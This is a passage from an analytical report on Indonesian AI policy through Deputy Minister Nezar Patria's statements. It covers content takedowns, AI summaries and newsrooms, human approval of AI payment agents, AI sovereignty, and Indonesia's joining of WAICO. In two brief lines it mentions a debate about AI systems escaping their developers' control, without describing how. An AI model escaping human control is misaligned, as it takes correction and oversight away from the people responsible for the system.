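Nezar relies on the ministry's power to remove content. Antara News' *Govt expands safeguards for children against deepfakes* reports that he has listed removal alongside digital literacy and police work in the ministry's response to deepfakes. Critics objected to the 2020 regulation long before Grok. ARTICLE 19's *Legal Analysis Indonesia Ministerial Regulation 5* (2021) found its definitions vague, its takedown orders sweeping and its penalties excessive. Human Rights Watch (2021) published a joint statement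 urging the government to repeal the regulation, and the signatories included AJI, the journalists' alliance that Nezar used to chair.

In February 2025, the ministry added SAMAN, a system for ordering platforms to take down users' posts and fining those that refuse. Malichatoen (2025) objects in *Kepmen Kominfo No. 522*, an AJI policy paper, that the decree behind SAMAN starts with pornography, gambling, terrorism and similar categories but allows the ministry to go beyond them. The ministry alone verifies complaints and hears objections. The formula for fines includes a "virality index", so a platform may pay more for leaving up a post that many people have seen.

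Nenden Sekar Arum, the director of SAFEnet, argues that platforms will take down posts they are unsure about, because fines can reach Rp500 million per item and the criteria include phrases such as "disturbing the public" (Shabrina, 2025, *Komdigi's SAMAN system raises concerns over freedom of expression*). Since March 2026, platforms have also had to respond to takedown orders within four hours.

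Some of the removals support the critics. Malichatoen writes that in June 2025 X notified two accounts that the ministry had reported their posts about the mass rapes of May 1998. In April 2026, Instagram hid a post by the independent outlet Magdalene in Indonesia at the ministry's request, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia’s digital tightrope* (2026). The post contained findings about an acid attack on a human rights activist, allegedly by military intelligence officers.

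The argument for blocking Grok still holds. Sexual fakes of real people are among the clearest cases for fast removal, and waiting for a court would leave the images circulating. AJI wants an exemption for professional journalism and a role for the Press Council before the ministry imposes sanctions. Under these proposals, a deepfake of a schoolgirl could still be removed within hours, but people outside the government would review a post like Magdalene's.

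### What AI does to newsrooms

Nezar speaks about journalism from experience, and he sees uses for AI in it. In November 2025 he said it could correct syntax, translate, transcribe interviews and do a first analysis of sentiment, which would give journalists more time to investigate and check sources. He worried about a loss of "human authenticity" and reminded editors that accuracy was their job, according to VOI's *Deputy Minister Of Communication And Trade Affirms Al Ethics And Regulations*.

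In February 2026, Nezar Patria argued that the biggest threat to journalism was the extraction of value from journalists' work "without a fair return to the media", rather than the replacement of journalists. When readers stop at an AI summary of an article, the publisher loses the visit and the advertising income. VOI's *AI Content Filtering Machine Summary, Komdigi Promotes Fair Compensation* reports his view that readers lose out too, because machine summaries drop nuance and humanity.

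He said on an Antara podcast that AI summaries in search engines had cut traffic to media websites by 40 to 70 percent. At a journalists' retreat, he put the fall at more than 40 percent and blamed search engines and automated news aggregators as well as AI platforms. Antara gives no source or period for that figure. A fall in traffic is plausible, but these figures can't show how much of it is due to AI summaries.

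Nezar proposes that platforms pay publishers for licences. The nearest existing rule is Presidential Regulation No. 32 of 2024, which President Widodo signed on 20 February 2024. It obliges platforms to negotiate commercial deals with publishers, according to webinar slides from the Bandung Institute of Technology (ITB, 2025). VOI's *Wamenkominfo Affirms Presidential Decree Publisher Rights Will Not Silence Press Freedom* (2024) reports that Nezar called it a "misunderstanding" to think the regulation would silence the press. In VOI's *Exclusive, Deputy Minister Of Communication And Information Nezar Patria* (2024), he said that the Press Council would form a committee to referee disputes. That committee now exists, and in December 2025 it helped run a forum on copyright and how to implement the regulation, according to Narasi (2025).

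Getting AI companies to pay for training on journalism is harder than getting them to pay for summaries of it. Nezar told the retreat that technology companies increasingly use journalism to train and power their systems, and called stronger copyright protection a priority. But until Indonesian law settles whether training needs permission, a publisher has little leverage when asking an AI company for a training licence. According to the ITB slides, better terms may not be enough, because Indonesian media would still have trouble engaging readers unless they changed their business model.

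Nezar has said little on record about how newsrooms should use AI. The Press Council issued AI guidelines in 2025, and in November of that year he recommended them, together with companies' internal rules, as a reference "for the time being". VOI's report includes no comment from him on what the guidelines require or whether newsrooms follow them.

### When the mistake has already happened

On 6 August 2026, Nezar argued that AI agents change the kind of risk regulators face. Earlier systems produced text, images or recommendations that a person could review before anything happened, but an agent acts directly. Kurniawan reported him as saying that an agent's mistake is no longer "a typo you can edit" but a consequence that has already happened.

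The contrast is a little too simple, because a forged nude does damage without any AI agent, and a bank can sometimes stop a transfer. The important question is whether anyone can undo the result, and agents make it urgent because they can do many irreversible things quickly.

Most of his examples come from banking. Later in August he described agents that negotiate and trade with other agents, and called for rules on how much authority they may have, who supervises them and who answers for losses. He also suggested that the ministry and the Financial Services Authority (OJK) jointly test such systems, according to Antara News' *Safeguards needed as agentic AI enters finance* (2026). In October he warned that a bank agent's error could cause large losses or even disorder across the economy, Antara reported. His example from health care was AI that helps diagnose disease and guide treatment,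 where a wrong answer endangers lives and a leak exposes patients' data. This example fits his argument about agents less well, since a doctor can still reject a diagnosis.

His recurring remedy is the "human in the loop". In June he said many experts had proposed it as part of a stricter protocol to keep important decisions under human supervision. Supervision could mean reading a log at the end of the day. But if the mistake has already happened by then, it follows from his own argument that a person must approve the action beforehand.

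### A payment agent at a furniture workshop

Suppose a furniture workshop in Semarang uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices, matches them with orders and sends transfers from the workshop's bank account. One morning a fraudster sends an invoice for Rp80 million that appears to come from the usual timber merchant but has a new account number.

An agent with full authority finds a matching order and pays. By the time the real merchant asks for his money, the fraudster has emptied the account. If a human must approve payments, the agent prepares the transfer and stops. The owner sees the payee, the amount and a note that the account number has changed, so she phones the merchant before approving it.

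Now suppose the agent asks her to approve every payment, 40 times a day. At 30 seconds each, this takes her 20 minutes. Phoning every supplier for five minutes would take more than three hours, which defeats the purpose of having an agent, so she glances at each request and taps "approve". After several hundred honest invoices, she will probably approve the forged one too, and her approval will only change who gets the blame.

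A better design would ask her less often. The agent could pay small, regular bills to known accounts by itself, up to a daily total so that a thief can't split one large theft into many small ones. It would ask her about new payees, changed account numbers and large sums, and show her what was unusual. The bank could also delay the first payment to a new account. Even then, she should call a number from her own records, because a deepfake voice might answer the number printed on the invoice.

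Having a person approve each payment works less well for the trades between agents that Nezar described, because a trade may be over before the person has read the request. People would instead have to decide beforehand how much the agent may spend and with whom it may deal.

Nezar's list of subjects for regulation includes "authority limits", so his approach could include this. Kurniawan reports that the planned human oversight is also supposed to be "meaningful", which should rule out an owner tapping to approve without thinking. In his reported speeches, Nezar does not specify which payments would need approval or how a regulator would distinguish a real check from a formality.

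### Attacks by AI agents

Requiring human approval doesn't stop a criminal's AI agent, because the criminal won't install the safeguard. In October 2026 Indonesia's cyber agency, BSSN, called for stronger defences as AI exposed new vulnerabilities. Juwita (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity agency urges stronger defenses as AI exposes new vulnerabilities* that governments abroad were then treating PHP2Shell, critical flaws in the web programming language PHP, as an emergency and taking some websites offline.

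Besides preparing the regulation, Nezar's ministry was working with BSSN in November to anticipate new and more dangerous cyberattacks, CNN Indonesia reported. In January he gave more specific advice, urging "security by design", which means that developers should build protection into a system from the start. He also said that nobody connected to a network is truly safe, and that passwords might one day lose their relevance.

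In these speeches, he warns of fraud, faulty decisions, attacks by criminals and, at the largest scale, economic disorder. As reported, he does not discuss in any of them whether advanced AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. His views on those risks are unknown.

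## What does he mean by AI sovereignty, and what does he want from other countries?

Foreign companies make most of the AI that Indonesians use, which limits what Indonesian rules can achieve. Nezar's answer is AI sovereignty. At the Merdeka AI Summit in South Jakarta in November 2026, he said that Indonesia should stay open to collaboration but needs a strong bargaining position. According to *Wamen Nezar* (Prayoga, 2026), the country must be able to set the priorities, rules and limits for AI at home, but it does not have to make all its technology itself.

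He also distinguished sovereignty over data from sovereignty over AI. A country that stores its data at home still lacks full control if someone else controls the model that processes them. He named two dangers of relying on a few global companies. One is vendor lock-in, where licence fees and technical ties make it hard to change supplier. The other is a "kill switch", the power to shut a system off from outside.

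### A health ministry with records in Jakarta

Suppose the health ministry keeps patient records in a Jakarta data centre and uses an American company's model to summarise them for doctors. If the model runs on servers abroad, a copy of the record leaves Indonesia every time a doctor asks for a summary. The company can change the model without asking the ministry, and the new version might stop mentioning allergies. The company can also close the ministry's account, or the US government can order it to do so.

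The ministry could insist that the company install the model in Jakarta. The records would then stay in the country, but the company would still set the price. Suppose the company raises the licence fee from Rp10 billion to Rp20 billion a year. A competitor might still charge Rp10 billion, but switching would cost Rp30 billion for rewriting the software, testing the new summaries and retraining staff. The ministry would need three years to recover that through the lower fee, so it would probably pay the higher one.

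A third option is to download a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run it on the ministry's own servers. Nobody abroad could then switch the model off. The ministry would still need imported chips, as well as engineers to test the model, adapt it and replace it when a better one appeared.

Nezar concludes that Indonesia also needs the ability to develop models. The example supports the more modest conclusion that much of the control comes from being able to switch suppliers. An Indonesian model that only one company in Jakarta can maintain could leave the ministry just as dependent as a foreign one. The case for local models is stronger where foreign models handle Indonesia's languages badly, or if foreign developers stop publishing their weights.

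### How much of this exists?

In July 2026 Nezar said that sovereignty had to cover the whole chain of things AI needs: electricity, water, chips, platforms and applications. Antara News' *Indonesia seeks AI sovereignty through local models, digital talent* (2026) reports that he said middle powers want their own AI because the major countries will use their mastery of the technology as a "choke point" to stay dominant.

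Indonesia is a long way from having that chain. A 15 July article was headlined *Indonesia 'nowhere' in global AI supply chain, deputy minister says* (Juwita, 2026). A week later, Patria told a startup event, "We have not yet become AI developers" (Antara News, 2026, *Indonesia must not lag in global AI supply chain*). He described a country that uses a lot of AI and has a growing number of AI startups, but depends on others for the technology.

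These remarks are more convincing than his optimistic ones. On 9 July he had listed computing capacity among Indonesia's strengths. In September Antara reported that he said the country had the foundations for advanced AI, including "forward-looking regulatory frameworks", though the president had not signed the main regulation.

For local models, Nezar points to initiatives to develop a national large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Companies are also selling domestic services, such as Deka LLM, a platform that gives Indonesian companies access to AI models and infrastructure. The Indonesian firm Lintasarta presented it in November 2026 (Suheriadi, 2026, *Perkuat Kedaulatan Ekosistem AI Nasional, Lintasarta Hadirkan Deka LLM*). By Nezar's distinction, a domestic platform is only part of the answer. If its models come from abroad and their makers can withdraw them, its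 customers have the same problem as the health ministry.

Computing is harder because it requires chips that Indonesia does not make. After meeting with an Indonesian chip design centre in July, Nezar said talent and infrastructure had to grow in parallel. He conceded that "we cannot do it alone" and proposed a Southeast Asian AI cluster, according to Antara News' *Ministry pushes for talent, infrastructure boost to build sovereign AI* (2026). A shared cluster would spread the cost, but its members would have to agree on where to put the machines and who gets to use them first, neither of which the report covers.

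He is more confident about people, and says young Indonesians can compete if they get access to computing and technical knowledge. The ministry's AI Talent Factory is meant to train some of them. But Antara's reports on his July speeches give no budget for talent or computing and no number of people trained, so they can't show whether the ministry is catching up.

He wants Indonesian technology companies to develop products and not just distribute foreign ones. If research and development is weak, he told the Merdeka summit, "we can't produce something new". This is probably the most important part of the programme and the hardest to achieve by urging companies, because a research team may cost money for years and produce nothing, while a distributor makes money on this year's sales. He has praised India for using government policy to support startups and chipmaking, but Prayoga's report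 of the summit speech mentions no subsidy or spending target that would change Indonesian companies' incentives.

### What can nickel buy?

Nezar's most distinctive proposal is to use Indonesia's minerals as bargaining power. At the Jakarta Geopolitical Forum on 9 July 2026, he said that Indonesia had the world's largest nickel reserves and was the second-largest producer of cobalt and the third-largest exporter of copper ore. According to Antara News' *Critical minerals vital for digital diplomacy in AI race* (2026), he wants to use these minerals to negotiate "better access to computing, technology transfer, and manufacturing partnerships".

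Nezar wants an exchange for AI similar to the one Indonesia got with nickel. Indonesia banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2020, and foreign companies that wanted the metal built smelters there. He warns that Indonesia will gain no leverage if it leaves processing and manufacturing to others.

Indonesia's minerals give it less leverage in AI, however. The companies that built smelters needed the nickel, but a company that designs AI chips needs very little of it, because nickel goes mainly into steel and batteries. Copper matters more to data centres, as Nezar says, but buyers can also get it from Chile or Peru. Indonesia would therefore have to offer battery metals to one set of companies in return for chips from another. Only governments could arrange that, and the American government matters most for advanced chips.

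Indonesia might still use its minerals to negotiate a better deal on a battery factory or a data centre. They are unlikely to get it a place in chipmaking unless it also has the engineers, electricity and customers that manufacturers look for. Threatening to withhold metals would also exploit the kind of choke point Nezar criticises, and the other side might respond with one of its own.

### The centre with Nvidia and Cisco

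On 11 July 2025 the ministry launched the Indonesia AI Center of Excellence with two American companies, the chip designer Nvidia and the network equipment maker Cisco. Suhenda reported that the centre would offer scholarships, certificates and courses, promote research, and attract and manage money for important projects. Nezar said it would also work on ethical audits and on standards for technology and safety.

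The centre's training could easily both build capacity and make Nvidia harder to replace, sometimes through the same engineer. Engineers who learn to prepare data, test a model and find its errors can use those skills on any supplier's machines. But suppliers also teach people to use their own products. Software written for Nvidia's chips often needs rewriting before it runs well on another company's, so a country whose engineers knew only Nvidia's tools would find it harder to switch.

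The plan to audit AI is a bigger worry because Nvidia and Cisco sell equipment to the companies and ministries whose systems the centre might examine. They also have an interest in standards that suit their products. The ministry could reduce this conflict of interest by limiting the partners to training and equipment, with no role in audits or standard-setting. It could also ask for courses that cover several suppliers' tools.

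Nezar called the centre an "implementation arm" that would turn the national AI roadmap into concrete programmes. More than a year later, the president has still not issued the roadmap, so the centre has no official plan to carry out. In July 2026, a year after the launch, Nezar said Indonesia was still at the "usage level". A year is too short to judge a training programme, but by then the ministry could have published how many people had completed one.

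### AI in public services

On 15 September 2026, at a demonstration day for public-sector AI projects, Nezar defined success as "better service, better decisions, fairer access, and greater dignity" in people's dealings with the state, rather than the number of AI systems in use. Antara News' *AI success in public services measured by real impact* (2026) also reports his warning that a solution that works in one place may fail in another without careful adaptation. He wants AI to fit local languages, norms, data and needs.

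The ministry's plans for closing Indonesia's AI gap focus on education, health, financial services and the public sector, according to CNN Indonesia's *Komdigi Ungkap 4 Langkah Strategis Tutup Kesenjangan AI di Indonesia* (2026). A much larger project shows what his test would require. In June 2026 the head of the National Economic Council announced that AI was "cleaning" the personal data of 270 million Indonesians across eight ministries. Halim (2026) objected in *Indonesia's largest AI experiment barely has safety net* that the council's head had presented this as a triumph when it should have come with a warning.

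Suppose the software corrects duplicate and outdated entries and gets 99.9 percent of people's records right. That would still leave 270,000 people with a wrong record, and some of them might lose a benefit because the software merged them with a neighbour of the same name. Counting the records cleaned would not uncover these errors. To apply Nezar's test, the government would have to check a sample of records by hand, compare errors between regions, count how many people got a mistake corrected, and measure how long it took.

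His test is sound, but someone has to carry it out and publish the results. The 15 September report names no office to do this and gives no measurements from the projects on display. A ministry that judges its own software will also be tempted to count users instead, because that number is easier to collect and usually goes up.

### ASEAN, UNESCO and the United Nations

When Nezar discusses cooperation with other countries, he is most specific about Southeast Asia. In October 2025 he named three areas for regional cooperation: protecting infrastructure, resilience against threats such as disinformation and cyberattacks, and innovation. VOI's *Deputy Minister Of Communication And Trade Nezar Emphasizes The Importance Of Regional* reports that he wanted a clear framework for sharing information about cyber threats and hoped for a long-term "security cooperation community".

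On 4 June 2026 he attended the signing of a memorandum between the ministry and the ASEAN Foundation for the ASEAN AI Ready training programme. He said that members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) shared problems in AI research and talent, according to JawaPos' *Bangun Generasi Siap AI, Komdigi Perluas Kolaborasi Digital di Kawasan ASEAN* (2026). Two weeks later Meutya Hafid went further and asked ASEAN to develop a common AI framework, according to Antara News' *Indonesia calls for joint ASEAN AI framework to bridge digital divide* (2026).

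Such a framework would suit Nezar's idea of bargaining power. A foreign company might ignore one country's request to disclose how its model works, but would find it harder to ignore the same request from the whole region. ASEAN published a guide on AI governance and ethics in 2024, but it is voluntary. To strengthen Indonesia's bargaining position, the members would have to make the same requests and be willing to turn away suppliers that did not comply.

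UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, the main reference for the 2023 circular, doesn't bind Indonesia either. UNESCO has assessed how ready Indonesia is to apply it. Such an assessment can identify missing laws or skills, but it doesn't oblige the government to supply them. At the first United Nations forum on AI, in July 2026, Indonesia called for a people-centred and collaborative approach to a global framework, according to Antara News' *Indonesia urges people-centered AI governance at first UN AI forum* (2026).

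In March 2026 Nezar also complained that global platforms such as Google, Meta and TikTok collect Indonesians' data on a large scale and use it to develop AI. He extended his complaint about the unpaid use of journalism to the work of academics and other creators. According to VOI's *Data of Indonesian Citizens as the Foundation of Global AI*, the government was studying the European Union's approach to data governance. His complaints are fair, but Indonesia could settle the copyright part in its own law.

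### Who asked for "safety by design"?

Indonesia also took a position on how fast companies should develop advanced AI, though it came from Meutya Hafid, not Nezar. At a press conference on 7 October 2026, she said that Indonesia agreed "not necessarily with slowing down AI itself" but with building in safety more cautiously, which takes time. Antara News' *Indonesia urges 'safety by design' in global AI development* (2026) places her remarks in a wider debate about AI-made cyberweapons and systems that escape their developers' control, but doesn't quote her on either danger.

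Meutya's position resembles Nezar's calls earlier in the year for "security by design" and "ethics by design", but her audience is harder for Indonesia to influence. Nezar was speaking partly to Indonesian developers, whom the ministry can regulate, while Meutya was addressing companies that develop the most advanced models. Indonesia, as Nezar admits, isn't yet a developer, and its main influence over these companies comes from controlling access to its market. It could require evidence of safety testing before a company offers a powerful model to Indonesians, but Mondaq's account of the January draft includes no such requirement.

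### Between Shanghai and Washington

On 16 July 2026 Indonesia signed the agreement to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China initiated. Its headquarters are in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Airlangga Hartarto, the coordinating minister for economic affairs, signed for Indonesia. President Prabowo had given the directive at a cabinet meeting three days earlier, according to Antara News' *Indonesia joins China-initiated global AI cooperation body* (2026). Nezar's fellow deputy minister, Angga Raka Prabowo, accompanied Airlangga, according to Shangbao Indonesia's *中国成立世界人工智能合作组织 印尼等29个国家成为创始国* (2026).

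The signature made Indonesia one of 29 founding members, along with Russia, Brazil, Malaysia and others. By early November there were 38, and China had become the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Indonesia had therefore not yet approved it, so this commitment also depends on a further step at home, either an act of parliament or a presidential regulation.

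Airlangga said that joining early would let Indonesia help shape the organisation's policies and structure. Antara News' *Indonesia ready to support open, inclusive AI ecosystem* (2026) reports that he described the president's aim as faster development and use of AI. Nezar is more concerned with dependence and bargaining power. The two aims are compatible as long as Indonesia does not accept whatever a large partner offers for the sake of speed.

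China has promised member countries an open-source AI platform and five years of training programmes. The example of the health ministry suggests that Indonesia should judge the platform by whether its engineers can download the models and run them in Jakarta, which would reduce the risk of a shut-off. If they can only use the models through servers in China, Indonesia would have a second foreign supplier that could cut off its access, though this is still better than having only one, provided that it keeps the first.

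Analysts warned that membership could limit Indonesia's access to American AI models and proprietary technology, according to *Indonesia’s AI ambitions test US-China balancing act* (Yuniar, 2026). They also pointed to a recent trade agreement with the United States that requires Indonesia to consult the American government before joining a digital trade pact that might harm the United States.

| Commitment | Indonesia's position | What it requires |
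|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | UNESCO member, with a readiness assessment | Nothing legally binding |
| ASEAN guide on AI governance and ethics | ASEAN member | Nothing legally binding |
| WAICO agreement | Signed in July 2026, not approved by early November | Full duties presumably wait for approval |
| Trade agreement with the United States | Agreed before WAICO's launch | Consultation before certain digital trade pacts |

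WAICO may not count as a digital trade pact, since its stated purpose is cooperation and governance. A duty to consult is weaker than a veto, because Indonesia could listen to American objections and still go ahead. But the American agreement has the most specific requirement in the table, and it fits badly with Nezar's definition of sovereignty. Indonesia would still set its own priorities for AI, but it would have to consult the United States before entering some agreements.
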